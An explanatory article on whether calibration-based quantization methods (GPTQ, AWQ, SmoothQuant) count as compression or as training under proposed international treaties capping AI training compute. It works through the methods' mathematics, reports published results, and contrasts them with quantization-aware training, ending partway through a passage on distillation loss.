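# Is calibration-based quantization compression or learning? GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant under treaty definitions of AI training

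## What quantization is, and why an agreement on AI training must classify it

Quantization stores the numbers that make up an AI model in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster on the same hardware. Developers and users mostly apply it after training. The simplest methods use only the model itself. Others, including GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, also run a small sample of text through the model and use the results to help determine the stored values. These methods are hard to classify under proposed international agreements to limit AI training, because they change a model in response to data, as training does, but don't use the procedure by which models are ordinarily trained.

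### How a model computes and how it trains

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds up the products and passes the resulting list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input text to the output. A language model's output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

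Training begins with weights that produce useless output and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For language models, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers commonly judge a quantized model by how much its perplexity has risen.

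To lower the loss, the training software computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The backward pass computes the gradient by carrying the error at the output back through the layers. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In the simplest version, it subtracts the weight's gradient entry times a small step size. A training run repeats this cycle over a very large body of text.

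Floating-point operations, or FLOP, are individual additions and multiplications, and their total is the usual measure of the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two FLOP per weight for each token and the backward pass takes another four, so the total grows with model size and the amount of text.

### Storing a weight in fewer bits

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. To move a model from 16 bits to 4, the software places a coarse grid over the range of the weights and stores only each weight's position on the grid. If the grid has a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is 2.37 steps from zero, which the software rounds and stores as the integer 2. When the model runs, the computer multiplies that integer by the step and gets 0.2, an error of 0.037. Four bits hold the integers from −8 to 7, so this grid covers weights from −0.8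 to 0.7. If a weight falls outside that range, the software must either clip it to the nearest end of the grid or use a wider step, which makes the other weights less exact.

Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, but only about 35 GB at 4 bits. The file must also record the step sizes, which adds about 1.1 GB if every 128 weights share one 16-bit step. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI work, has 80 GB of memory, so the quantized weights fit on one chip with room to spare, instead of needing two. Some methods also quantize the activations, which speeds up the arithmetic.

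Round-to-nearest quantization moves each weight to the closest grid value and uses no data. Calibration-based quantization uses a small sample of inputs, the calibration data, to help decide which values to store for an already trained model, normally without a backward pass. Quantization-aware training includes a backward pass and uses the rounded weights in the forward pass, so that the model adapts to the coarser grid.

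A small example shows why the data help. Suppose a layer adds two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.237, and the inputs are always equal. The correct output is 0.474 times the input. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.2, which gives 0.4, an error of 0.074. Rounding one weight up to 0.3 instead is less accurate for that weight alone, but it gives a total of 0.5 and reduces the error to 0.026. If the inputs were always equal and opposite, rounding one weight up would do harm, because the outputs cancel exactly with the original weights and with two weights of 0.2. The weights are the same in both cases, so the quantizer needs a sample of inputs to tell which rounding is better, and the file it produces depends on that sample.

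### What a limit on training has to define

An agreement that limits AI training needs a rule for which changes to weights count as training. The rule would plainly cover training a new model from scratch but not copying a file. Round-to-nearest quantization is also fairly easy to classify, since anyone who has the original weights and the grid can reproduce the result without any data. Calibration-based quantization is harder to classify because its result also depends on the calibration data.

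Most proposals for an agreement do not settle whether calibration-based quantization counts as training, because they set limits on computation and define training only loosely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and governments can monitor the concentrated supply chain for the chips. But the review also found that researchers disagree about whether the total should include only the initial training on a large body of text, or also later improvements to the model and even its use. Calibration takes place after the initial training and before use, so it is among the steps in dispute.

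*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early and complete draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues credit jointly to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The draft borrows principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would agree to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, civilian or military, of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", and to regulate systems above a lower "Danger Threshold". Both thresholds would initially be based on the computation required to develop a system. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds and negotiate towards an international agency to verify compliance.

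Article I defines nine terms, including "compute" and "floating-point operations", but not "training", "development" or "weights". The draft doesn't mention quantization either, so any verdict on calibration is an interpretation of its wording rather than a position Miotti and Wasil took. A 4-bit copy of a prohibited model would presumably stay prohibited on any reading, because developing it took all the computation that went into the original. The missing definitions matter for permitted models. If calibration is development, its FLOP are added to the model's total, and the quantized copy might count as a new system that needs its own clearance. If calibration is preparation for use, neither follows. The definition of compute helps little, because it covers the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models.

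The draft's definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". A calibrated model usually performs better than one rounded to nearest, but usually no better than the 16-bit original, so whether calibration improves performance depends on the comparison. Article III, on revising the thresholds, recognizes that possessing and using dangerous systems will take fewer computing resources over time. Quantization is one of the techniques that reduce these requirements. However, the thresholds count the computation used to develop a model, which does not change when the model needs less memory to run.

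Later drafts are more detailed. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones, restrict some research and gather AI chips into supervised facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft sets a separate, stricter limit for post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training. That limit makes it more pressing to know what counts as post-training.

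Enforcing an agreement by monitoring chips raises the same question. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring starts with telling whether chips are running existing models (inference) or training new ones. Calibration without a backward pass looks like inference while it runs, since much of it is forward passes through an existing model, but it produces a file of changed weights.

A 2026 proposal would build the same distinction into hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group describe a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only inference chips, some with an approved model's weights fixed in the circuits. A manufacturer would have good reason to quantize those weights first, because fewer bits need less circuitry. Someone would then have to decide whether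 a 4-bit version is still the approved model.

Not every proposal depends on the word "training" in this way. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Under such a limit, it would matter less whether quantization is called training. Quantization normally raises perplexity a little, so it would move a model slightly further from the limit. However, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison between the companies misleading.

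### No agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to identify the general-purpose models subject to extra duties, but it does not cap that computation. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training either.

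The agreements that governments and companies reached in the autumn of 2026 are weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments had also discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

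Trump and Xi Jinping then met in China and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not cover training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a separate subject, ended on 21 November with two more years of discussion planned and no commitment to binding rules.

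The most ambitious plan now before governments is Britain's "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt during the British presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but none of them limits training. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the compact is still a British proposal and not a binding agreement. Few people know what form it will take, according to Politico reporting relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

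For now, classifying calibration is a drafting problem, and no inspector has had to rule on a real case. It could become a practical problem well before any cap. MIRI expects governments to approach its draft in stages. At an early stage, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs, and even that would require them to agree on what a training run is.

There are three answers to examine. The first is that calibration is compression, because its purpose is to reproduce an existing model in less space and it uses data only to keep the copy faithful. The second is that calibration is learning, because it sets weights by reducing an error measured on data, and doing so without a backward pass is only a difference in method. The third is that an agreement should judge a procedure by how much computation it uses or how far it changes what the model can do, rather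 than by whether it is labeled compression or learning.

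## How GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant set weights from calibration data

In the example with two weights of 0.237, the better rounding depended on whether the two inputs rose together or moved in opposite directions. A layer in a large language model has thousands of inputs, and many of them move together to some degree. GPTQ measures these correlations on the calibration data and uses them to determine how to round each weight. AWQ and SmoothQuant use much less information from the data. They measure how large each input is, rescale the weights accordingly, and then round to the nearest grid value.

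### The error that GPTQ reduces

A layer's weights form a matrix W, a table in which each row produces one output and each column holds the weights that multiply one input. Engineers call each input position a channel. When the calibration data run through the model, the layer's inputs form a second matrix, X, with one column for every token. The product WX contains all the layer's outputs on the sample. If Q is the quantized version of W, the layer error is

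‖WX − QX‖²

In words, subtract the quantized layer's outputs from the original ones, square each difference and add up the squares.

GPTQ compares the quantized layer's output with WX, the output of the original layer. Unlike training, it never checks the model's prediction against the token that actually came next. The original weights have a layer error of zero, so GPTQ can at best match the original layer's output on the calibration sample.

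Even that is difficult, because the weights interact. A row of 4,096 weights on a 4-bit grid has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, and the effect of rounding one weight up depends on what happens to the others. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. GPTQ settles for a good answer, which it finds with the help of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. The Hessian gives the rate at which the error grows when weights change, singly or in pairs. For the layer error it has a simple form, the same for every row of W:

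H = 2XXᵀ

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The entry of XXᵀ for inputs i and j is the product of the two inputs, summed over all tokens. It is large and positive if the two inputs usually have the same sign, negative if they usually have opposite signs, and near zero if they are unrelated. The formula for H contains only inputs, with no weights or correct answers, so forward passes over the sample are enough to compute it.

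### From pruning to rounding

The rule that GPTQ applies to this matrix began as a way to remove weights altogether. In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, asked which weight of a trained network they could set to zero at the least cost, and how the remaining weights should change to make up for it. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, starts from a network whose training has reached a minimum of the error. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the error by about ½δᵀHδ. Minimizing this cost, on the condition that weight q becomes zero, gives a formula for the best change to all the weights at once:

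δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

Removing weight w_q raises the error by w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), where [H⁻¹]_qq is the qth diagonal entry of the inverse of the Hessian H. Removing the smallest weight therefore doesn't always raise the error least. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Damage, ignored the off-diagonal entries of H, which amounts to assuming that weights don't interact.

Hassibi and Stork tried the methods on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They started from several trained versions of the network, and only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a harmless weight every time. Its formula also brought the error back to zero without further gradient descent. On a standard logic problem, their 14-weight pruned network matched the accuracy of a 58-weight network.

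Unlike GPTQ's Hessian, Hassibi and Stork's describes the training error, which compares the network's outputs with the desired ones. This difference matters for the dispute over training. They dropped the term that contains the comparison with desired outputs, since it is small in a well-trained network, but they still needed the derivative of the network's output with respect to every weight in every layer. GPTQ needs no such derivatives, because it deals with one layer at a time and a layer's output is its weights times its inputs.

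A later version of Optimal Brain Surgeon worked on one layer at a time, but it chose all the weights to remove from a single calculation of the Hessian. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, removed one weight at a time instead and updated the Hessian after each. Applied to the layer error in this way, the formula is exact at every step, because the layer error is a true quadratic and the original weights sit precisely at its minimum. They also saw that the same derivation works for rounding. It is enough to require that weight q becomes quant(w_q), the nearest grid value, instead of zero:

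δ = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

If the only grid value is zero, this is the old pruning rule. The resulting method, Optimal Brain Quantization, goes through a row one weight at a time. It rounds the weight that adds the least error, shifts all the unrounded weights, deletes the rounded weight from H⁻¹ and repeats. A weight may shift many times before it is rounded, and its final grid value may not be the one nearest its original value.

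Frantar, Singh and Alistarh calibrated on 1,024 random training examples. The method took about an hour to quantize ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights. Its running time grows with the number of rows in a weight matrix times the cube of the number of columns, so it was too slow for models with billions of weights.

### How GPTQ made the method fast enough

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, sped the method up more than a thousandfold. Their first change was to round the weights in every row in the same order, one column at a time. If each row instead starts with the weight whose rounding adds the least error, the order differs between rows, and each row needs its own version of H⁻¹. They found that any fixed order works nearly as well on large layers, probably because the least-error-first order leaves the weights that add the most error until last, when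 few others remain to compensate for them. Since every row has the same inputs, a shared order lets one H⁻¹ serve them all. In a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this cuts the computation by a factor of roughly 4,096.

Updating the whole matrix after every column is also slow, because the chip has to move many numbers to and from memory and does little arithmetic with each. However, the rounding of a column depends only on the updates to that column, so updates to later columns can wait. GPTQ therefore processes 128 columns at a time, applying updates within the batch immediately and updating the rest of the matrix when the batch is complete. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but quantizing very large models is about ten times faster.

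The last problem was that small numerical errors accumulate when H⁻¹ is updated repeatedly. On models with more than a few billion weights, these errors almost always spoiled at least a few layers by making the compensation push the weights in the wrong direction. GPTQ avoids the repeated updates by computing everything it needs from H⁻¹ in advance, using a Cholesky decomposition, a standard and numerically stable way of writing a matrix of this type as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. It also adds a small constant, 1% of the average diagonal entry, to the diagonal of H.

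GPTQ therefore finishes using a layer's calibration data before it rounds the layer's first weight. After that, it uses only W and the precomputed matrix. It passes over the columns once and calculates each shift with a formula rather than through many small steps.

The layers still depend on one another, because GPTQ loads and quantizes one block of six layers at a time, then runs the sample through the quantized block to get the inputs for the next. The quantized layers in later blocks therefore have to reproduce what their original weights would output on these slightly altered inputs. Frantar and colleagues found that this gave noticeably better results than using inputs from the original model, with almost no extra computation.

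### The same weights with different data

A case with two weights is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that both weights are 0.6 and the grid consists of the whole numbers. The two inputs average zero, have equal variance and have a correlation of r, which runs from −1 if they are always opposite to 1 if they always move together. If quantization changes the weights by e₁ and e₂, the average squared error of the output, in units of the input variance, is

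e₁² + e₂² + 2r·e₁·e₂

Round-to-nearest turns (0.6, 0.6) into (1, 1) regardless of the data, so each weight changes by 0.4. At r = 0.9 the changes reinforce each other, and the error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.288 = 0.608.

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, then compensates by moving the second weight by −0.9 × 0.4 = −0.36, from 0.6 to 0.24. At 0.24 the error would be about 0.030, but 0.24 is not on the grid, so GPTQ rounds it to 0, which raises the error to 0.088. The result, (1, 0), has about one seventh of the error of plain rounding.

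At r = −0.9 the compensation has the opposite sign. The second weight moves up to 0.96 and rounds to 1, so GPTQ gives (1, 1) with an error of 0.032. The original weights, grid and algorithm are the same, but the second stored weight is now 1 instead of 0 because the data are different. The result switches from (1, 1) to (1, 0) as r rises past 0.25, where (1, 0) starts to have the smaller error.

The example also shows that a smaller error in the outputs can come with a larger change in the weights. At r = 0.9, the squared distance from the original weights is 0.32 after round-to-nearest and 0.52 after GPTQ. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* that, in full-size models too, reducing the layer error on a small sample can move the weights far enough from the originals to hurt performance on other tasks. When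 they added a penalty for moving away from the original weights, Llama-2-7B did best across eight tests with a moderate penalty. In the example with r = 0.9, an agreement that measured movement in the weights would therefore treat GPTQ as the larger alteration, whereas one that measured changes in output would treat round-to-nearest as the larger.

### What the GPTQ experiments found

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each (about 262,000 tokens) from C4, a collection of web pages. They chose generic text so that the sample would contain nothing specific to the tests that followed. On one Nvidia A100 chip, GPTQ took 4.2 hours to quantize OPT-175B and 3.8 hours to quantize BLOOM-176B, then the largest openly available models of their kind. Training a model of that size takes tens to hundreds of GPU-years.

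The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a test set drawn from Wikipedia. All the quantized versions use the same kind of grid, with one step size per row of each weight matrix.

| Model | Original, 16 bits | Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | Round-to-nearest, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | 13,000 | 20.97 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
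| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 571 | 8.64 |

At 4 bits, round-to-nearest made OPT-175B worse than the original OPT-13B, a model less than a tenth of its size, while GPTQ raised OPT-175B's perplexity by only 0.03 points. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest made every model in the table unusable. GPTQ kept them usable, though the small ones degraded. The 3-bit OPT-175B took up about 63 GB and ran on a single A100, while the 16-bit version needed five.

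The quantized 4-bit OPT-175B did better than the 16-bit original on one test, scoring 76.8% against 75.6% on LAMBADA, in which a model completes passages. But its perplexity was slightly worse on all three collections of text that Frantar and colleagues used, so overall the model appears to have kept its abilities rather than gained any.

GPTQ also works with finer grids, in which each group of 128 weights in a row shares a step size. It can set each group's step size when it reaches that group, using weights already shifted by earlier compensation. When it does, the step sizes also depend on the calibration data.

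### AWQ: rescaling the columns that matter most

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, is based on the finding that a few columns of weights matter far more than the rest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1% of the weight columns at 16 bits. When they kept the columns whose inputs were largest on average, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.39, close to the original model's 10.86. Keeping the columns with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37, and keeping random columns did not help. Even keeping 0.1% of the columns, chosen by input size, lowered it to 11.58. AWQ needs calibration data because the columns that matter can't be identified from the weights alone.

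Hardware handles a mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit columns poorly, so AWQ instead protects the important columns by multiplying each one by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching input by s. Without rounding, this leaves the product unchanged. With rounding, it shrinks the error by a factor of s on average, though some weights don't benefit. For example, on a grid with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 rounds to 0.2, an error of 0.037. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.474, it rounds to 0.5. Halving the input then makes the effective weight 0.25, an error of 0.013.

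This works only while the grid's step stays the same. The step depends on the largest weight in each group, and scaling up one column usually doesn't change that maximum. If s is too large, though, the scaled weights become the new maximum and the whole group gets a coarser grid. When Lin and colleagues scaled the most important 1% of columns in OPT-6.7B, perplexity fell from 23.54 with no scaling to 11.92 at s = 2, then rose to 12.36 at s = 4, where 21% of the groups had a different step.

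To balance the two effects, AWQ gives each channel a scale that grows with the size of its input:

s_j = (mean of |X_j|)^α

X_j is input channel j, and its mean comes from the calibration data, a small sample of the Pile, a large text collection. The exponent α is a single number between 0 (no scaling) and 1 (scales proportional to the inputs). AWQ tries a grid of 20 values, quantizes the layer with each and keeps the value that gives the smallest layer error. It then clips extreme weights to reduce the error further. The division by s_j can usually be folded into the operation just before the layer, so the finished model needs no extra step.

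Lin and colleagues chose a plain search because rounding has no useful derivative. A slight change in a weight either leaves the rounded value alone or makes it jump. They tried using approximate gradients and found the results unstable. They emphasize that AWQ uses neither backpropagation nor the kind of regression that GPTQ performs, and they argue that this makes it less likely to overfit the calibration data. AWQ still chooses among candidates by their error on the data. But the data determine only one exponent and a list of averages in its scaling, whereas in GPTQ they influence the rounding of every weight separately.

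Lin and colleagues also tested GPTQ and AWQ on newer models, with a separate step size for every 128 weights. For Llama-2-70B at 4 bits, perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.46 with round-to-nearest, 3.42 with GPTQ and 3.41 with AWQ. At 3 bits, the figures were 3.98, 3.88 and 3.74. On the original LLaMA-7B at 4 bits, GPTQ was worse than round-to-nearest, at 6.22 against 5.96. Changing the column order lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 5.83.

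These gaps are far smaller than those on OPT. The benefit of calibration data evidently depends on the model and the grid, and it may be small with 4 bits and small groups. In some cases, then, developers would lose little under a treaty that permitted round-to-nearest but treated calibration as training. At 2 bits they would lose a great deal, because round-to-nearest fails completely. Lin and colleagues got lower perplexity at that width by combining AWQ with GPTQ than by using GPTQ alone.

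### SmoothQuant: making activations easier to round

In their original form, GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights. The chip converts each weight back to a 16-bit number before multiplying, so these methods reduce memory use and the time spent moving data. Using a chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic requires rounding the activations too, which is much harder in large language models than rounding the weights.

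Outliers make activations hard to round to 8 bits. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes channels whose activations are about 100 times larger than most others. An 8-bit grid has 256 values, so if it has to cover an activation of 100, a channel that never exceeds 1 can use only two or three of them. When Xiao and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of OPT-175B to 8 bits without correction, its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 66.9% to 35.5%, and its perplexity on WikiText rose from 10.99 to 93,080.

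The outliers appear in the same few channels for every token, so giving each channel its own step size restored nearly all the accuracy in simulation. Fast matrix hardware can't work that way. A layer's output is a sum over all the channels, and the chip adds up the integer products before it applies any step size, so every term in the sum must share the same one.

SmoothQuant gets around this by moving some of the spread from the activations into the weights, which have room to spare. It divides each input channel j by a number s_j and multiplies the matching column of weights by the same number. In matrix form,

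WX = (WS)(S⁻¹X)

where S is a matrix with the numbers s_j on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each term in the layer's sum is a weight times an input. One factor is now s_j times larger and the other s_j times smaller, so the product is the same. In full precision, the rescaled model therefore computes the same function as the original, apart from the tiny errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. As with AWQ, the division can usually go into the operation before the layer. The weights in the file have changed, but until SmoothQuant rounds them, the model's behavior has not.

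The scale for each channel is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

where max|X_j| is the largest activation in the channel on the calibration data and max|W_j| is the largest weight in the matching column. At α = 1 all the difficulty moves to the weights, and at α = 0 it all moves to the activations. At α = 0.5 the activations and weights of each channel end up with the same maximum. Suppose that one channel reaches 64, an ordinary channel reaches 1 and the largest weight for each is 0.25. The scales are 16 and 2. After rescaling, the large channel reaches 4 and the ordinary one 0.5, so the ratio between them has dropped from 64 to 8. The ordinary channel now has about 32 grid values to work with instead of 4.

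Xiao and colleagues took the maxima from 512 random sentences of the Pile. An α of 0.5 suited all the OPT and BLOOM models, while other models needed up to 0.9. The fastest version of SmoothQuant also uses the same 512 sentences to fix the step sizes for the activations in advance. With this version, the 8-bit OPT-175B had an average accuracy of 66.8% and a perplexity of 11.17, almost the same as the original. Quantization let OPT-175B run on four chips instead of eight, at a similar or better speed.

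After smoothing, SmoothQuant rounds each weight to the nearest grid value and does not adjust other weights to compensate for the error. Zhao and colleagues express its scales and AWQ's with one general formula, which divides a statistic of the activations, raised to one power, by a statistic of the weights, raised to another. SmoothQuant uses the maximum of each, while AWQ uses the mean of the activations and omits the weights.

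### Which of these methods developers use in 2026

GPTQ and AWQ remain standard tools for 4-bit weights. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, has a companion program, LLM Compressor, for quantizing them. vLLM's *Choosing the right compression algorithm* recommends GPTQ or AWQ for better accuracy at 4 bits, SmoothQuant for quantizing weights and activations together, and round-to-nearest for speed and simplicity. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows*, which documents a commercial product, also lists AWQ and GPTQ for 4-bit weights. Researchers still use the two methods as reference points. Basta (2026) included both among the seven techniques whose energy use he measured in *Towards Green AI*. Zhao and colleagues treat searching for scales, as AWQ does, and working from XXᵀ, as GPTQ does, as the two dominant approaches to quantizing weights.

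Neither GPTQ nor AWQ has clearly displaced the other. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) compared them on a 70-billion-weight reasoning model. Both 4-bit files were 38 GB. GPTQ had the lower perplexity, but AWQ scored higher on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the study went on to use AWQ. GPTQ sometimes appears as OPTQ, the name used in the conference version of the original paper (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026).

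SmoothQuant has a narrower role than the other two methods. Xiao and colleagues designed it for 8-bit activations, which it suits well, and developers can combine it with other methods. On its own, it works poorly with 4-bit activations. In the same 2026 comparison, SmoothQuant with 4-bit weights and activations had a perplexity of 220, against about 12 for a newer method that rotates the activations to spread out the outliers.

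The grids have changed more than the algorithms. The 2022 and 2023 papers used evenly spaced integers, whereas vLLM now also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, whose values lie closer together near zero. GPTQ's rule still works because it rounds to the nearest grid value, and the grid doesn't have to be evenly spaced. According to vLLM's guide, round-to-nearest also does well with these formats, so some of today's quantization needs no calibration data. The guide also includes AutoRound, which uses the signs of gradients to adjust the rounding. "Calibration" in current software therefore covers some procedures that use gradients, as well as GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, which do not.

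### What each method takes from the data

None of the three algorithms uses the next token in the calibration text as a target. The text supplies only realistic inputs, and the original model supplies what the quantized layer has to match. The one possible exception is SmoothQuant's α. Xiao and colleagues chose it with a quick search on a held-out part of the Pile, and if they scored the candidates by perplexity, next-token targets influenced the choice.

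The methods differ most in how many quantities they fit. The table uses a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights.

| Method | Statistic of the calibration data | What it changes | Quantities it fits to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | None | Moves each weight to the nearest grid value | None |
| GPTQ | XXᵀ, the summed products of every pair of inputs: about 8.4 million distinct numbers | The grid value of each weight, one at a time, with compensation in the rest of the row | Up to 16.8 million, one grid value per weight |
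| AWQ | The mean size of each input: 4,096 numbers, plus the layer error for each of 20 candidate exponents | The scale of each weight column before rounding, with the reverse change in the preceding operation; also clips extreme weights | One exponent per layer, plus the clipping limits; the 4,096 scales follow from the formula |
| SmoothQuant | The largest size of each input: 4,096 numbers | The scale of each weight column before rounding, with the reverse change in the preceding operation | At most one exponent, usually shared by the whole model; the 4,096 scales follow from the formula. The fastest version also fixes step sizes for the activations |

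## How quantization-aware training works and how it differs

GPTQ rounds each weight once, whereas quantization-aware training rounds the weights thousands of times, each time measuring how the rounding affects the model's final output and adjusting the weights in response. It is ordinary training, except that the forward pass uses rounded weights and the backward pass uses a substitute for the gradient of rounding, which would otherwise be zero.

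### A rounded copy at every step

Developers usually start from a model that has already gone through ordinary training. The software keeps its weights in full precision and repeats five operations:

1. Round the full-precision weights to the grid.
2. Run a batch of text through the model with the rounded copies, rounding the activations too if the finished model will use quantized activations.
3. Compute the loss at the model's output.
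4. Run the backward pass to get a gradient for each weight.
5. Update the full-precision weights and discard the rounded copies.

At the end of quantization-aware training, the developer keeps only the rounded weights. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this procedure from low-precision training, which also rounds the gradients to save time. Quantization-aware training keeps the gradients precise, so it reduces the resources needed to run the finished model but not those needed to train it.

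Quantization-aware training keeps full-precision weights so that small changes can accumulate. If the grid consists of whole numbers, a weight of 0.48 rounds to 0. The backward pass gives a gradient of −0.5, so raising the weight should lower the loss. With a learning rate (the step size of the update) of 0.1, the software adds 0.05. The weight becomes 0.53 and now rounds to 1. If the gradient were only −0.05, each update would add 0.005, and the rounded weight would stay at 0 for four updates before changing to 1 on the fifth. Software that stored only the rounded weight would add 0.005 to 0 and round back to 0 each time.

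Most training software also keeps a record of past gradients. AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. For 70 billion weights at four bytes per number, these averages alone take 560 GB. GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant need no record of past gradients.

### A substitute for the gradient of rounding

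Strictly speaking, the gradient for the weight of 0.48 is zero, not −0.5, because moving the weight to 0.481 leaves its rounded copy at 0. AWQ uses a plain search because of this same lack of a useful derivative. The backward pass multiplies slopes together as it works back through the model, so a single slope of zero would make the weight's gradient zero, and the weight would never change.

The straight-through estimator replaces that zero with a one. If w is the full-precision weight, w_q its rounded copy and L the loss, it assumes that

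∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂w_q

The software calculates how the loss would change if the rounded weight could move slightly, then applies that gradient to the full-precision weight. For 3 and 4 bits, *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this only while the weight lies within the range of the grid. Outside that range, clipping fixes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. *ParetoQ* also trains the grid's step size by the same method.

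The substitute is only approximate. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (Dremov, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting gradients as biased and noisier than those of full-precision training. The earlier pair of weights, both 0.6 and whose inputs have a correlation of 0.9, shows what can go wrong. If training reduces the same squared error as GPTQ, the gradient for each weight is 1.52 at first, when both round to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both fall to 0.448 and round to 0. Both then get a gradient of −2.28, rise to 0.676 and round to 1 again. The pair keeps moving between (1, 1) and (0, 0) and never reaches (1, 0), the much better answer that GPTQ finds in one pass. In real training, different batches push the two weights by different amounts, and the learning rate normally shrinks during the run, which helps them settle. But a method with a backward pass doesn't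 automatically round better than one without. Its main advantages are that it can try many roundings and take into account their combined effect on the final output.

### Predicting the text or copying the original model

The loss in the third operation can measure either of two things. The usual choice is the cross-entropy of ordinary training, which scores the model on the next token in the text. The alternative is distillation, in which the original model acts as a "teacher" and the quantized "student" has to reproduce its probabilities for every possible next token. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

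D = Σ p_teacher(y) × log(p_teacher(y) / p_student(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y, and D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

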